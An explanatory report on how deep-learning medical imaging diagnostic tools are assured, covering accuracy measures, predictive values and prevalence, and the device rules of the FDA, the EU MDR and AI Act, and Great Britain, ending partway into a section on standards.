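# Assurance of deep-learning diagnostic tools in medicine: what the frameworks require and how compliance is checked

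## What assurance means for a diagnostic tool that learns from data

Deep-learning diagnostic tools are computer programs that analyse medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans, mammograms, retinal photographs and tissue slides, for signs of disease. Their makers fit a large mathematical model, called a neural network, to examples labelled with the right answer, instead of writing the rules for recognising disease by hand. Assurance means showing, with evidence that others can check, that such a tool is safe and accurate enough for a stated use, and that it stays so once hospitals rely on it.

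Diagnostic software that learns from data is older than deep learning. Samala, Drukker and colleagues (2024), in *AI and machine learning in medical imaging*, trace it to 1995, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a machine-learning system for examining cervical cell slides. A program that looked for masses and calcium specks on mammograms followed in 1998. Deep networks reached medical imaging around 2015, and the number of devices then rose steeply. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 FDA authorisations of AI-enabled devices up to the end of 2025, including 331 in 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025. The count includes new versions of old products and some non-diagnostic software, such as programs for planning radiotherapy, and it does not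 measure how many hospitals use the authorised devices.

### How a network learns, and why reading its code settles little

A deep network turns a digital image, which is a grid of numbers, into a score by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sums. The weights start out more or less random, so the first scores are meaningless. Developers then feed in an image whose answer they know, such as a mammogram from a woman with biopsy-proven cancer, and measure the gap between the score and the correct label. The training program uses calculus to work out which way to move each weight to narrow the gap, and shifts every weight slightly that way. Over many thousands of images and many repetitions, the scores of diseased and healthy cases separate. The maker then usually freezes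 the weights and sells the trained network.

In a program that calculates drug doses, an inspector can find the line of code that sets the maximum dose and compare it with the pharmacopoeia. A neural network has no such line, because its behaviour depends on weights, often millions of them, that no person chose and that do not correspond one by one to clinical rules. A reviewer can read the network's code and confirm that it multiplies and adds correctly, but this is little evidence that its diagnoses are correct.

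Samala and colleagues describe "shortcut learning", in which a network's output comes to depend on some feature other than the disease. In their example, the output of a model meant to grade the severity of COVID-19 tracked the presence of breathing tubes. Very ill patients often have tubes, so such a model can score well on images from the hospital that supplied the training data, then fail on a very ill patient who has no tube yet. Researchers are trying to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people can understand, but for now the main way to learn how a tool behaves is to run it on cases and count its errors. That count comes from a finite sample and applies only to patients and images that resemble it. Samala and colleagues therefore warn that a system can pass every conventional test in a controlled environment and still not be ready for the clinic.

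### The kinds of tool, and what an error costs

US regulators classify imaging software by what it gives the clinician. The categories matter for assurance because the same wrong output causes different harm in each.

Computer-assisted detection (CADe) software marks places on an image that may be abnormal. DeepHealth's Chest XRay, for example, detects and localises suspected abnormalities on chest radiographs. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that it builds on a foundation model, a large network that developers first train on broad data and then adapt. The US rule for many products of this type (AGORA, *21 CFR § 892.2070 ("Medical image analyzer")*) prohibits using them to replace the radiologist's review, to triage or to recommend a diagnosis, so the radiologist still examines the whole image. A false mark takes up the radiologist's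 time and sometimes leads to a needless follow-up scan. If the software misses a lesion, the patient is roughly as well off as she would have been without the software, unless the radiologist has come to look less carefully at unmarked areas.

Computer-assisted diagnosis (CADx) software goes further and characterises a finding. The FDA's 2022 guidance on detection software gives the example of a program that marks lung nodules on CT and adds a probability of malignancy for each. Many products both detect and characterise findings, including the breast ultrasound tool described in Imaging Technology News' *AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound Receives FDA Clearance* (2026). Under eCFR's *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the clinical user makes the decisions about diagnosis and treatment. A falsely low score can lead that user to decide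 against a biopsy, and a falsely high one can lead to surgery on a harmless lump.

Computer-assisted triage (CADt) software changes the order in which scans are read. CuraRad-ICH, which the FDA (2020) cleared as triage and notification software, moves head CTs with suspected bleeding up the queue. The rule for this class, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids the software to mark any location on the original image or to remove any case from the reading queue. If the software misses a bleed, the scan therefore waits its ordinary turn, and the patient loses the time a correct alert would have saved. A false alert delays the reading of someone else's scan. These delays can be serious, because an hour may matter a great deal in a stroke or a haemorrhage.

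Autonomous software issues a result that no clinician has checked against the image. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, analyses retinal photographs for eye damage from diabetes. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, it returns one of two results if the images are good enough: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or rescreen in 12 months. A false negative can therefore leave a patient untreated for a year. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the Berlin company Vara announced European certification in September 2026 for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist reading them. Vara calls this "autonomous triage", a confusing term because US regulators use "triage" for software that never takes a case away from the radiologist.

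Newer products do not fit any of these categories well. In November 2026, Harrison.ai announced that the FDA had granted Breakthrough Device Designation to its software for drafting radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation speeds up review but does not authorise sale. A drafted report can be wrong in many ways, which makes it much harder to decide what a test of its accuracy should count.

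### Claim, evidence and independent check

Assurance has three parts: a claim about what the tool does, evidence for the claim, and a check by someone other than the person making it. (Some industries require all three in one structured argument, a safety case.)

The central claim is the intended use, the maker's statement of what the tool does, on which patients and images, and for which user. The statement for IDx-DR, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* copies from the FDA's record, is a good example. Health care providers may use the software to detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, on images from one camera, the Topcon NW400. The evidence behind the authorisation does not cover using the software on children or with another camera.

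Vara's case shows that the evidence cited for a diagnostic tool may not test the use claimed for it. The company cites PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in German breast screening, as the basis for its certificate. But in PRAIM radiologists read mammograms with AI support, and The Next Web notes that the study did not test the software reporting cases alone. The certificate may still be sound, since a private assessor reviewed the application and may have had other data. Outsiders cannot tell, because Vara has not named the assessor and the largest published study tested a related but different use.

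Five parties share the work.

- **The maker** writes the intended use, builds and tests the tool, and assembles the evidence. After the sale it has a legal duty to keep gathering evidence, known as post-market surveillance.
- **The regulator or notified body** decides whether the evidence is good enough for sale. In the United States this is the FDA. In the European Union it is usually a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices before they carry the CE mark.
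- **Standards bodies** write the common technical rules that the others refer to, on subjects from risk management to image file formats.
- **The hospital** chooses the tool, tests it on local patients, trains the staff and watches performance.
- **The clinician** uses the output within the intended use, remains responsible for the decisions left to human judgement, and reports results that look wrong.

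The regulator mostly reviews tests that the maker has run. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers to "measure and report" their own software's performance but does not promise to repeat the measurement. So the hospital is often the first party to try the tool on cases that the maker did not select. Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, recommend that hospitals treat a new tool as they would a newly installed scanner, by testing it on arrival, recording its baseline performance, monitoring it, and validating it again after any change in workflow that could affect the output. They also recommend that makers supply reference images, expected results and tolerance limits. They complain that no standard protocols exist for such local checks.

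### Measuring accuracy

Every accuracy figure is based on comparing the tool's output with a reference standard, the best available answer for each case. The FDA's guidance lists several sources for this standard: a biopsy or laboratory test, later imaging, another follow-up examination, the output of another device, or the judgement of reviewing clinicians. The choice of source affects the result. If a panel of radiologists sets the standard, a cancer they all missed is recorded as healthy tissue, and a tool that correctly flags it is marked as giving a false positive. The FDA advises makers to decide how they will set the reference standard before the evaluation begins, and to keep the clinicians who set it out of the study that measures how well doctors perform with the tool.

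With a reference standard in hand, each case falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are diseased cases that the tool flags and false negatives (FN) are diseased cases that it leaves unflagged. False positives (FP) are healthy cases that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are healthy cases that it leaves alone. Four ratios follow:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of diseased cases that the tool flags.
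- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that have the disease.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) = TN / (TN + FN), the share of unflagged cases that are free of it.

Most networks output a continuous score, and the tool flags cases that score above a chosen operating threshold. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. A single sensitivity figure therefore describes only one setting of the tool, and a maker can improve it by accepting more false alarms. The AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold, does not depend on which threshold the maker chooses. It equals the probability that the tool scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, and runs from 0.5 for a test no better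 than chance to 1.0 for a perfect test (Habibzadeh, 2025, *Diagnostic tests performance indices*). However, the AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no hospital would use.

The AUC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a tool outputs and the frequencies observed. For a perfectly calibrated tool, P(disease | output = p) = p. For example, of 100 nodules given a 10% probability of cancer, about ten should turn out to be cancer. If a programmer halved every output of such a tool, the AUC would stay the same because the ranking of cases would not change, but every stated probability would be half what it should be.

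### Why a figure needs a population

Sensitivity starts from patients whose disease status is known. A doctor with a flagged scan has the opposite problem and needs the PPV, which depends on prevalence, the share of tested people who have the disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might test 1,000 patients in a specialist clinic, where 20% have the disease, and 1,000 people at a screening centre, where 1% do.

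| | Clinic, 20% prevalence | Screening, 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased / healthy | 200 / 800 | 10 / 990 |
| True positives | 180 | 9 |
| False positives | 80 | 99 |
| False negatives | 20 | 1 |
| PPV | 180 / 260 = 69% | 9 / 108 = 8% |
| NPV | 720 / 740 = 97% | 891 / 892 = 99.9% |

The software is identical in both columns, but about two in three flags are correct in the clinic, compared with one in twelve at the screening centre. Even a prevalence of 1% is high for breast screening. In PRAIM the radiologists found about six cancers per 1,000 women, and at that prevalence the PPV would drop to about 5%.

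People often mistake sensitivity for PPV. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a prostate test that is positive in about 86% of men with the cancer, which does not mean that a man with a positive result almost certainly has it. Test sets can reinforce this mistake. Developers like to collect sets in which half the cases are diseased, because sets for rare diseases would otherwise contain too few diseased cases to measure sensitivity. In such a set, the PPV of the tool above would also be 90%.

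The effect shows up in real products. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports a PPV of 49.6% to 60.8% for these tools among unselected emergency patients, and a higher PPV in groups where bleeding is more common, such as trauma patients. Fewer than 2% of unflagged scans in a typical emergency department contain a bleed. That rate is tolerable while a radiologist still reads every scan. If nobody read the unflagged scans, the department could miss up to 20 bleeds per 1,000 of them.

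Sensitivity and specificity vary less between settings than predictive values do, but they still vary. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, covering 416 studies, in which specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity hardly changed. Other differences between the data a tool was developed on and the data it is used on, which specialists call dataset shift, can change both. An accuracy figure such as 90% is therefore incomplete without the patients, threshold and reference standard used to measure it.

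### From recorded cases to live ones

How a study's cases were selected also matters. In a retrospective study, investigators run the tool on images that hospitals have already stored, often with the outcome known. This is quick and cheap and puts no patient at risk, but the investigators choose the cases, and unclear or poor-quality images can get left out. In a prospective study, they fix the plan first and then include patients as they arrive, including difficult cases. A prospective study need not influence care. Mahmood and colleagues recommend that hospitals first run a new tool in shadow mode, on live cases but without letting clinicians act on its output. This shows how accurate the tool is on the hospital's own patients, but testing whether it improves doctors' decisions requires a study in which they see the output.

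Evidence about a tool builds up over its life, within limits that laws and standards set. The first evidence, available before or at the time of sale, consists of public documents in which makers and regulators describe the product, audits of the data behind it, and tests on recorded cases, ideally from hospitals that supplied none of the development data. Reader studies and prospective trials then measure what clinicians do with the output. After a hospital buys the tool, the hospital's own audits and statistical monitoring can reveal a decline in performance. Incident reports and recalls come last, usually after something has gone wrong with a patient or a batch of scans.

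## What the law requires in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Device law determines how much evidence must exist before a hospital can buy a tool, and who examines that evidence. The rules are easiest to compare by following one product through each market. Suppose a company has built software that marks suspicious findings on adults' chest X-rays. It only draws a box around a possible lung nodule, and a radiologist still reads every image. It gives no probability of cancer and does not change the order in which images are read. Small changes to this description can change which rules apply.

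### United States: why X-ray software is a device

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a device. Congress narrowed that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed administrative programs, wellness apps, electronic patient records and some clinical decision support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Decision-support software is excluded if, among other things, it gives recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. A program that warns that two prescribed drugs interact and cites the published evidence might be excluded, because the doctor can read the evidence and disagree.

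The chest X-ray software cannot qualify. The same provision of the Act, now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, has an exception for any function intended to "acquire, process, or analyze a medical image", which remains a device. One practical argument for the exception is that a radiologist cannot trace how a neural network arrived at a mark, but the exception also applies to programs whose workings are perfectly clear. The FDA has recently loosened its guidance on decision support, but guidance cannot remove a statutory exception.

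### Classes and routes to market

US law sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). All makers must meet general controls, such as registering with the FDA, reporting adverse events and running a quality system. For class II devices, the FDA can add special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. A class III device needs premarket approval (PMA), and the maker must develop clinical evidence to support it.

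A new type of device is in class III by default, however low its risk. The usual way to avoid this is 510(k) clearance, which most AI-enabled devices have used. The manufacturer picks a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that its own product is substantially equivalent. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) confirms that an AI-enabled device can meet these conditions with a predicate that has no AI. Because the new device is judged against the predicate, a mediocre predicate sets a low standard unless a special control sets a higher one.

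If no predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request. When the FDA grants one, it creates a new device type with its own special controls, and later makers can use the first product as their predicate. IDx-DR, the autonomous retinal tool, reached the market this way.

Software that detects lung nodules on X-rays used to need premarket approval. The FDA's order *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers*, published in January 2020, moved it to class II, together with software that detects breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound and tooth decay on dental X-rays. One commenter supported the move but wanted makers to collect performance data after sale where necessary. The commenter also asked for periodic retraining of clinicians and a defined quality-assurance process.

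The FDA rejected all of this. It had regulated such products for nearly 20 years without requiring post-market studies, and had seen no sign that they were needed. In the ten years before its 2018 proposal, it knew of no incident reports about the products and only one recall, for a product distributed without approval. It also kept its general power to order surveillance of class II devices under certain conditions.

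This record is weaker evidence than it looks. If the software and the radiologist both miss a nodule, nobody in the reading room has an obvious reason to report a faulty device. Most of those 20 years also predate the use of deep networks in radiology.

### The special controls for radiology software

The rules for radiology software are grouped together in the Code of Federal Regulations, and the current text is available on eCFR. They all require the maker to describe the algorithm, fix the test protocol in advance, report results in suitable accuracy measures, document the software and summarise the tests in the labelling. They differ mainly in what the tests have to show.

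| Rule (21 CFR) | Type of software | What the tests must show |
|---|---|---|
| 892.2060 | Diagnosis of lesions suspicious for cancer (CADx) | Readers perform better with the software; the maker also tests the software alone |
| 892.2070 | Detection (CADe) | Readers perform better with the software; the maker also characterises the software alone |
| 892.2080 | Triage (CADt) | Triage is effective, for example because clinicians open urgent images sooner; the maker also tests the software alone |
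| 892.2090 | Detection and diagnosis combined | Readers who match the intended users perform better with the software; the maker also tests the software alone, including where it places its marks |

The rule that best fits the example product is 892.2070. It requires the maker to demonstrate that the software "improves reader performance in the intended use population", so a high AUC for the software alone is not enough. How the maker must demonstrate this is less clear, because the rule lists standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons "or a reader study, as applicable", which seems to leave room to argue that a full reader study is unnecessary. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a separate final guidance, gives more detailed advice for some detection software.

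The test set must also contain enough cases from important groups of patients and types of image for the maker to work out confidence intervals for each. This can be the most expensive sentence in the rule. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval around a sensitivity *p*, measured on *n* diseased cases, is

*p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

If the software finds 90% of nodules in a subgroup with 50 diseased cases, the confidence interval runs from about 82% to 98%. With 500 diseased cases, it narrows to about 87% to 93%. The rule does not set a minimum number of cases or a maximum width, so the maker and the FDA reviewer have to decide what is enough.

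Surprisingly, section 892.2070 sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity and does not ask for a description of the training data. Nor does it expressly require the test images to be independent of the training data, let alone to come from other hospitals. An FDA reviewer would probably object to a test on images from the training set, but could not base the objection on the wording of this rule. By contrast, section 892.2055, which the FDA published in June 2026 for quantitative imaging software, requires both a detailed description of the training data and an independent test set. Section 892.2090, published a year earlier, requires test cases that represent the typical patient population and allows makers to add extra cases only to get enough from important groups.

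Section 892.2070 may not govern every version of the product. In its 2022 guidance on detection software, the FDA lists chest X-ray detection under 892.2050, the rule for systems that manage and process medical images. The guidance's examples include lung nodules on X-rays, which 892.2070 also names. The special controls in 892.2050 are voluntary standards for image and video formats, such as DICOM. The guidance also recommends testing the software's accuracy, both alone and when clinicians use it, but these recommendations are not binding. A sensible maker would ask the FDA which rule applies before designing its study.

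The functions a maker adds can also change which rule applies. If the software gives a probability of cancer for each box, it falls under 892.2060 or 892.2090 instead, and adding an alert that prioritizes urgent images brings in 892.2080.

### The FDA's draft guidance on the life cycle of AI-enabled devices

The special controls for detection software barely cover how a maker built its network or how it performs years after the sale. The FDA addressed both in its January 2025 draft guidance, which covers 510(k), De Novo and PMA applications. The agency said this would be the first guidance to cover AI-enabled devices comprehensively over their whole life (quoted in Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*).

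The draft guidance is not yet final, and the FDA marks it "Not for implementation" on its website. For fiscal 2026 the agency put the final version on its B-list, which holds documents it will publish if resources permit (FDA, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*), but did not publish it that year. On 1 October 2026 it made the guidance a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even a final version would not be law. The word "should" in FDA guidance marks a recommendation, and a maker may take another approach that satisfies the statute. However, reviewers can ask for more information, so a maker that ignores the guidance risks delay.

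The FDA asks for an account of both the training and the test images. The maker should name the hospitals that supplied them, give the dates and size of each set, and state the limitations. The maker may remove faulty or duplicate records from the training data, but should process test data only in ways that match real use, since a test on cleaned-up images would overstate the software's performance. The maker should also explain how it set the reference standard and how uncertain that standard is. If a panel of radiologists set it, the application should give their number and qualifications, what information they could see, how much they disagreed, and how the maker resolved unclear cases.

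According to the FDA, developers should not have access to the test data, which should generally come from hospitals that supplied none of the development data. This amounts to external validation, which the special control for detection software does not mention. The purpose is to guard against shortcut learning. In the FDA's example, a network learns to rely on the rulers that appear in photographs of melanoma. If the test photographs of melanoma also include rulers, the network will score well and the mistake will be very hard to find. The FDA also warns that images from abroad may give misleading results if patients or medical practice there differ from those in the United States.

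Machine-learning developers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model during training, but in device law it means confirming, with objective evidence, that the device consistently meets the requirements for its intended use. The FDA wants makers to avoid the first meaning in their applications. This is sensible because a network's score on data used to tune it usually overstates its performance. The agency recommends reporting performance with measures such as sensitivity, specificity, AUC and predictive values, each with a confidence interval.

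It also expects separate results by patients' sex, age, race, ethnicity and severity of disease, and by hospital and imaging equipment. If users can choose among several operating thresholds, the maker should give subgroup results for each. A company that reports on two sexes, four age bands and five makes of X-ray machine at three thresholds needs enough diseased cases to support each of 33 sensitivity figures.

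Much of this information should reach the buyer through the labelling. The FDA wants the label to disclose that the device uses AI, how automated it is, which equipment it works with, what data the maker used to develop and test it, and how well it performed. The label should also state known limitations, even those too mild for a formal warning. For instance, if the training set held only a few cases of a rare form of a disease, a doctor may want to know that when the software suggests that diagnosis. Makers can present the information as a model card, a short standard summary, but don't have to. The agency treats missing or confusing information as a hazard, which the maker should cover in its risk assessment along with more familiar software faults.

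The last item is a plan for monitoring performance after sale. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the plan would set out how the maker collects and analyses data to detect changes in performance, and how it looks for causes such as a shift in the incoming images. It would also cover the release of updates and corrections. A maker may seek advance authorisation for foreseeable changes through a predetermined change control plan. If safe use depends on monitoring by the hospital, the label should explain how to do it. This goes well beyond the FDA's position in 2020, when it saw no need to make post-market data a special control for detection software. The monitoring plan is still only a draft recommendation, and will remain so until the FDA writes monitoring into a rule or the terms of an authorisation.

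### European Union: the device regulations

The EU has two device regulations. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that analyses images of the patient, so it applies to the chest X-ray product. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on samples taken from the body, including software that reads tissue slides. It has its own classes, A to D, and software for diagnosing cancer normally falls into class C, the second highest.

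Rule 11 of the MDR puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa at least. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. If the X-ray software only draws a radiologist's attention to a spot, it will more plausibly fall in class IIa or IIb, because guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group also takes account of how strongly the output influences the decision. A literal reading of the rule might put it in class III, since a missed lung cancer can kill. An outside assessor checks class IIb products more closely than class IIa ones, examining the technical file of at least one representative device in each generic group of the maker's devices. For class IIa, the assessor need only sample one from each broader category.

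The assessor is a notified body, which the maker chooses and pays. It audits the quality system and reviews the technical documentation against the safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the MDR. These requirements are broad. Software must give repeatable and reliable results in line with its intended use, and the maker must develop and verify it according to the state of the art. The annex does not mention training data or results for subgroups.

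The main requirement is clinical evaluation, under Article 61. The maker has to plan it, gather the clinical data, judge their quality and keep the evaluation up to date for as long as the product is on sale. For software, the Coordination Group divides the evaluation into three parts. In the example, the maker would show that a nodule on an X-ray is associated with lung disease, that the software finds nodules accurately, and that its output is useful for the intended patients and users. The first can usually be shown from the medical literature.

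The MDR does not require the maker of a class IIa or IIb program to run a new clinical investigation. The maker can rely on published studies, on its own tests with stored images, or on data from another product if it proves that the two are equivalent. It proposes and justifies a level of evidence, which the notified body accepts or rejects. This requirement is broader and less definite than the US special control, since the MDR does not require radiologists to perform better with the software than without it.

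Makers have complained for years about slow and unpredictable reviews. In May 2026 the European Commission set maximum times, which Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* lists as 30 days for reviewing the application, 120 for auditing the quality system, 90 for verifying the product and 20 for issuing the certificate. Time the maker spends answering questions does not count, and the limits do not apply to contracts signed before 25 February 2027. The limits may speed up reviews, but they do not change the evidence a maker needs. Notified bodies are concerned that they may not have enough staff to comply.

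### European Union: the AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) adds a second set of duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A medical device that is an AI system, or contains one as a safety component, is high-risk if the device regulations require a third party, called a notified body, to assess it. Taylor Wessing explains that this covers nearly all diagnostic software, because only some of the lowest-risk devices can be sold without that assessment. The chest X-ray product is in class IIa or above, so it is high-risk.

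The main duties fall on the maker, which the Act calls the provider.

- Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for the whole life of the product. The maker must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, test against measures and thresholds fixed beforehand, and pay attention to effects on children and other vulnerable groups.
- Article 10 covers data governance. The maker must keep track of where the training, validation and test data came from and how people labelled them, look for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and identify gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the setting in which hospitals will use the product.
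- Article 11 requires technical documentation before sale, detailed enough for an assessor to check compliance. A medical device maker can put this in the same file as its MDR documentation.
- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can trace risks and follow how it is working.
- Article 13 obliges the maker to give users instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.
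- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. The radiologist must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the product's life, including resistance to attempts to corrupt the training data or to fool the network with manipulated images.

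Hospitals also have duties under Article 26. They must follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, monitor the system in use, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

Much of this overlaps with the MDR, which already requires risk management, technical documentation and post-market surveillance. Articles 10 and 12 of the Act add the most, because they give an assessor legal grounds to ask how representative the training images are and whether the product keeps usable records. The MDR covers these points only in general wording. But the Act relies on qualitative terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative", and sets no minimum accuracy. It does not explicitly require a test on images from other hospitals, though such a test is one way to satisfy Articles 10 and 15. The notified body that reviews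 the device under the MDR is meant to check the Act's requirements in the same procedure.

None of the high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028 in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, because the technical standards, guidance and assessment bodies were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Products already on the market when the duties start will have to meet the main requirements only if their makers later change the design significantly, so older versions of a tool could stay in use for years without meeting them.

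According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission also gains the power to limit AI Act requirements that duplicate the device regulations, and AI functions that serve only convenience or efficiency no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health. Neither change is likely to exempt diagnostic software from the Act. A separate proposal would move medical devices largely out of the Act's direct scope, but until legislators adopt it, makers must prepare for both the Act and the device regulations.

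### Great Britain and Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland follows the EU device regulations. Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on the EU directives that the MDR replaced. Its regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

The old classification rules contain little about software. They put active diagnostic devices in class IIa if they allow "direct diagnosis", and most others in class I. The maker of the chest X-ray product could argue that its software belongs in class I because it only points to places for a radiologist to examine. If that argument holds, the company declares conformity itself and registers the product with the MHRA, and no outsider reviews the evidence before sale. In class IIa or above, an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, audits the quality system and examines technical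 files. In either case the maker needs a clinical evaluation and technical documentation. No British statute sets requirements for training data, subgroup results or logging in medical AI, although a National Commission is advising on how to regulate it.

Britain accepts devices that carry the CE mark under the MDR until 30 June 2030, and about 90% of the medical devices used there are CE-marked, according to Morgan Lewis. For those devices, British patients rely on an assessment by a notified body in the EU. The MHRA consulted from February to April 2026 on recognising CE marks indefinitely. If Britain keeps accepting them, manufacturers that adapt new products to the AI Act after August 2028 will supply the same products to British hospitals, even though no British law requires those changes.

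The government has also published draft regulations to replace much of the 2002 framework, with adoption expected in December 2026. They would bring classification closer to the EU's, strengthen the requirements for safety, performance and technical documentation, and control unsubstantiated claims. They would also let approved bodies rely on assessments from Australia, Canada and the United States, with options depending on the risk class and the type of foreign assessment. For the chest X-ray software, a US clearance could then shorten the British review. The assurance it provided would depend on what the FDA had examined, and in a 510(k) review the FDA assesses whether a device is equivalent to a US predicate.

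### The written requirements side by side

The table lists the requirements for the chest X-ray software as of late 2026. The US column is correct if the software falls under 892.2070, and the EU column is correct if it is in class IIa or IIb.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Binding: enough test cases from important groups. Draft guidance: origin, make-up and labelling of training and test data | MDR: no specific rule on training data. AI Act, from August 2028: representative data, checks for bias and gaps | No specific rule on training data |
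| External testing | Not in the special control. Draft guidance: test data generally from other sites | Not expressly required | Not expressly required |
| Clinical evidence | Evidence that readers perform better with the software | Clinical evaluation; a new clinical study is not compulsory | Clinical evaluation under the older rules |
| Documentation | Algorithm description, test protocol and results, software and hazard files, detailed labelling | Technical documentation and clinical evaluation report. AI Act, from August 2028: added AI documentation and automatic logs | Technical documentation; the 2026 draft would strengthen it |
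| Monitoring | Binding: adverse event reports and a quality system. Draft guidance: a performance monitoring plan | Post-market surveillance. AI Act, from August 2028: monitoring by maker and hospital | Post-market surveillance, under rules amended in June 2025 |
| Who checks before sale | The FDA | A notified body | An approved body, or an EU notified body for CE-marked products; the maker alone in class I |

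## Standards, certification and safety cases

Device law leaves many decisions to the maker, including how to search for hazards and how many hospitals to test in. Other frameworks give more detailed guidance, though few are binding. Some are principles, which state goals. Auditable standards contain requirements that an inspector can check one by one, and a certificate records that an inspector has checked them. A safety case is an argument that connects the evidence about a tool to the claim that it is safe enough to use.

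| Framework | What it is | Who follows it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Machine Learning Practice (GMLP) | Ten principles | Makers | Nobody directly |
| FUTURE-AI | Principles with recommended practices | Developers and researchers | Nobody |
| ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 | Auditable standards | Makers | Regulators and notified bodies |
| BS 30440 | Auditable standard that can lead to a certificate | Makers | An auditor |
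| NICE evidence standards framework | Evidence requirements for purchasing | Makers and NHS buyers | The buyer |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Recommendations, with an optional certificate | US hospitals | The Joint Commission, for the certificate |
| AMLAS | Method of argument | Makers | Whoever reviews the safety case |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | NHS standards that require a safety case | Makers and NHS organisations | No central body |

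### GMLP and FUTURE-AI

National regulators coordinate their rules through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) lists ten principles. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, call them practically identical to a set that the United States, Britain and Canada issued in 2021. Several of the principles go further than the binding rules. Makers should keep test data independent of training data, taking account of any patients, hospitals or scanning methods the two share, assess how well clinicians perform with the tool, and watch for a decline in performance after deployment.

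The principles are loosely worded. Under the fourth, the extent of external validation should be "proportionate to risk", so a maker that tests in one outside hospital and another that tests in ten could both say they comply. The forum describes the principles as a call to action for standards bodies and regulators. IMDRF's later draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026), links each principle to steps in a product's life and adds lists of accuracy measures and labelling items.

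Karim Lekadir and colleagues published the FUTURE-AI guideline in the *BMJ* in 2025. A panel of 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on its six principles (fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability) and 30 practices for putting them into effect. The guideline recommends some practices more strongly for tools ready for the clinic than for early research. The panel's agreement is a good reason to take the list seriously, but it is not evidence that tools built this way harm fewer patients.

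### Risk management and software standards

ISO 14971 sets out how manufacturers should manage risk, which it defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates each risk, reduces the unacceptable ones and keeps checking after sale. It should first try to design hazards out, then add protective measures, and use warnings last. For example, a warning in the manual guards against automation bias less well than software that hides its marks until the radiologist has read the image. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so manufacturers write their own criteria, and auditors check that they have applied them.

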